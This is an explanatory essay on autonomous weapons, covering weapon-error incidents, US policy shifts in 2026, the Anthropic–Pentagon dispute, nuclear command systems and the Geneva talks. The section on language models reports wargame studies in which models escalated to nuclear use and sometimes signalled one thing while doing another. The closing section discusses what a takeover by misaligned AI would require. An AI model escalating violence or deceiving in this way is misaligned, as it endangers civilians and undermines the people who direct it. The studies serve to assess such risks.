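Armed forces also fear falling behind. If an enemy lets its weapons decide and you don't, you may lose because you are slower. If the enemy holds back, delegating gives you an advantage. So delegating looks better whatever the enemy does, even if both sides would be safer if neither did. General Selva's doubts about other countries came from much the same worry.

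This reasoning assumes that delegation brings an advantage. A weapon that an enemy can fool, or that attacks its own side, may be worse than a slower one. The argument is strong when the target is a missile 30 seconds away, but weak when it is a building that analysts have watched for a week.

Some supporters go further and argue that machines could make fewer fatal mistakes than frightened people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Human involvement made the outcome worse, because the crew believed the airliner was descending towards them when the ship's computer had correctly recorded it as climbing.

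### How delegation goes wrong

In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. Unlike in the Vincennes case, the software was wrong. It had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery's operators had about a minute to overrule it. A British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognizing threats rather than spotting false alarms.

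Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. More reliable software can make this bias worse, because an operator who has seen 999 correct warnings has had little practice at doubting them and is likely to accept the thousandth even if it is false.

People can also misunderstand how much they have delegated. A few days after the Tornado's loss, another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The battery's commander, reacting to a false track, ordered the launchers to be made ready but didn't intend to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

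Jamming makes errors harder to correct. If the software in the 70 drones without a radio link picks the wrong target one time in ten, about seven drones will attack the wrong target, and nobody will be able to stop them. All seven errors may share a cause, because identical copies of a program tend to make the same mistakes.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks. When the drones arrive, 20 minutes after the sighting, the tanks have scattered. The drones search the area for individual tanks and attack in a way that breaks the laws of war. The commander had approved a target that no longer existed when the drones attacked, so it is unclear how far the commander is to blame.

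Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that the commander remains accountable because "you cannot hold a machine accountable". That rule is surely right, but a commander can fairly accept responsibility only for a weapon whose behaviour is reasonably predictable.

Hinds also objects that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is wrong in itself, and that better technology can't fix this. Proof that a machine kills fewer civilians wouldn't answer the objection, so someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths will find it unpersuasive.

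The last danger is escalation. Suppose two hostile countries patrol a border with armed drones that return fire automatically. One drone mistakes a reflection for a shot and fires. The other side's drones respond, and both countries could lose dozens of aircraft before either government knows that a fight has started. Escalation of this kind requires only fast weapons and a mistake. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended, though one war game is slim evidence.

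### What American policy allows

The main US policy is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive that the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It exempts mines, unarmed vehicles and autonomous capabilities in cyberspace.

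This doesn't mean that a human must approve each attack, though people often read it that way. When the department released the 2023 version, an official told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It sets testing requirements, and senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs (Selva's old post), must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

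There is no agreed definition of "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right amount of judgement varies with the situation. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military doesn't currently authorize offensive fully autonomous weapons, though the department has never said so directly. Just Security also says there are no known reports of their use.

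The policy began to change in 2026. On 9 January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the military must accept "any lawful use" of it (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it orders a new directive on autonomy in weapons and the rapid adoption of the most advanced AI models from several suppliers. The department had 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. The 2023 text remains the policy until a replacement is in force, and any defence secretary can rewrite such a policy without asking Congress.

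Some senators wanted firmer rules. The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define it to include human supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of how it selected targets. The bill would also direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Liang adds that the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds from the testing office that would have to check these weapons. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was far from certain that Congress would pass the Senate's language.

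The Pentagon is reorganizing faster than the law is changing. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to choose its commander by 7 January. Congress has to authorize a command of this kind, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't pass the legislation.

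Despite its name, the command's job is to combine the military's scattered drone programmes and produce cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers. Many of these could still have a person in the loop. The command's creation is therefore good evidence that the United States wants far more robots, but weaker evidence of how much it will let them decide.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's "any lawful use" order soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose contracts barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the new terms within three days. Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's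 systems a "significant supply chain risk", and an order followed to remove the company's products within 180 days.

Courts have since split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on a parallel set of measures, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her ruling, the Pentagon may choose another supplier but may not forbid its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

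On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain under a different law, from 2018. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny reported. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged in late November that the full court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

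These rulings concern how far a government may go against a company that refuses its terms, not whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. The government can reasonably argue that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a private supplier shouldn't have a veto. But "any lawful use" restricts the military only as much as the law does, and no American law or directive bans weapons that choose their own targets. With several suppliers available, one company's refusal is also unlikely to stop the military for long.

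### Nuclear weapons are a separate case

Drones can make thousands of small mistakes, but a single mistake by a nuclear force may be catastrophic, so arguments for machine control that work for air defence don't apply to nuclear forces.

The best-known example used to argue for keeping a person in nuclear decisions happened near Moscow on 26 September 1983. A Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm because he thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

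Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so the claim that he single-handedly saved the world is an exaggeration. He contributed background knowledge that the designers hadn't put into the system. A modern AI might well know that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, but it could still fail in another unusual situation, and there is very little real data on nuclear attacks to train or test it on.

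Keeping a human in the loop helps only if that person has time to think. Scientific American quotes former senator Sam Nunn and others, who want to give leaders more time to decide and warn that AI can "dangerously compress" that time. If AI halves the time a president has for a decision, the president is still in the loop but less able to recognize a false alarm, as Petrov did.

The Soviet Union came closest to building a real Skynet, with a system called Perimeter that entered service in the mid-1980s. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether it could still communicate with the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, the authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew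 could send up command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet designers considered making the system fully automatic but kept the crew. The system was also meant to be stabilizing, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if an attack kills the whole government has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Whether it made the world safer is debatable, partly because the Soviet Union kept it secret, and an enemy who didn't know about it couldn't be deterred by it.

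Nuclear powers have since promised to keep people in charge, starting with the United States, Britain and France in 2022. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later Congress made it US policy that AI must not weaken the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would go further and prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

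These commitments are useful but narrow. The Biden–Xi statement has no means of verification, and it doesn't bind Russia. Liang notes that the Senate draft would still allow AI to help with nuclear targeting, since it leaves out a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. An AI that supplies the warning, picks the targets and recommends a response could greatly influence the decision without making it.

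Fear of deception might also weaken these promises. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI, told Scientific American that governments are less likely to give AI control of nuclear weapons than of conventional ones. But he accepted that they might give it control of nuclear weapons if they thought AI was better than people at recognizing an enemy's AI-generated misinformation.

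### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have tried to find out what AI would do with such power by letting language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The countries could choose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict. A version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most violent, and it gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for one nuclear attack.

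Those models are now very old. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six crises between two nuclear-armed states, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match.

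At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type intended for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent, however badly it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. The models often reasoned well about what their opponents believed, and sometimes signalled one thing and did another. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when the game had a known deadline.

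The rules also included accidents, which made an action more severe than the model had chosen. These occurred in 86% of the games. The opponent saw only the result, so it could blame the model for an attack the model hadn't ordered.

The 95% figure doesn't mean that an AI in charge of real missiles would use them 95% of the time. Payne put the models in severe crises and gave them a long list of escalating options, many of them nuclear. No people played the same games, so we can't tell whether humans would have done better. The models may also have treated the crises as fiction, and most strategy games and thrillers in their training data depend on someone refusing to back down.

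A model trained to be polite and harmless in conversation may not be cautious in a war. The models in Payne's experiments had safety training and still used nuclear weapons. The deadline result also suggests that a model's behaviour in one type of crisis may be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

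According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the delegates agreed instead that a group of government experts will "elaborate" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. The states will not decide whether it should be binding until it has been drafted.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They and most other participants argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

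Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology, and held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines and, NPR reports, proposed discussing them for five years. The convention works by consensus, so either country could block a treaty alone.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted it, and Human Rights Watch had warned beforehand that a failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The praise and the regret are both fair, because the experts now have a text to write and a deadline, but the countries with the most advanced weapons have made no commitments.

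The 98 states could write a treaty without Russia and the United States. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after talks under the same convention had produced only weak rules. Most of the world joined, and the stigma against the mines influenced even some countries that stayed out. But in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, and cheating would be easier, since a country could turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one by updating its software.

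Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that criminals and other private groups can buy or build some of these weapons too. A treaty between governments wouldn't bind these groups, though it could make the parts harder to get.

### Which parts of Skynet need a superintelligence?

Much of the first half of the Skynet story could happen with the technology of 2026, or even of 1986. Machines that kill without a person's approval already exist in limited forms. A government could connect a computer to its nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union came close, leaving only a bunker crew between the two. Without that crew, a false alarm like the one in 1983 could start a nuclear war, even if the computer were neither self-aware nor hostile.

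Real weapons can also be hard or impossible to shut down, as in the film, though for more ordinary reasons. A drone with a jammed radio can't receive an order to stop, and a system built to retaliate after its commanders are dead must work without them. The ship's operator may have an off switch but only two seconds to reach it.

Skynet's plan to attack Russia so that Russia would destroy America is harder to classify. It requires predicting how an enemy will respond and being willing to exploit that response. The language models in Payne's experiment showed some of this skill in a game, so a government that put one in command might get a crude version of the skill without superintelligence. But those models played for their assigned side, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they would have turned against it.

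Handing control of weapons to machines can't by itself cause the rest of the film's events. A weapon that attacks whatever matches its target description may kill many of the wrong people, but it stops when it runs out of ammunition or fuel. To hunt survivors for decades, Skynet needs two things the RAND team lists as requirements for extinction: the goal of wiping out humanity and the ability to keep going without people. That would take misaligned AI with far broader abilities than any army's AI has today.
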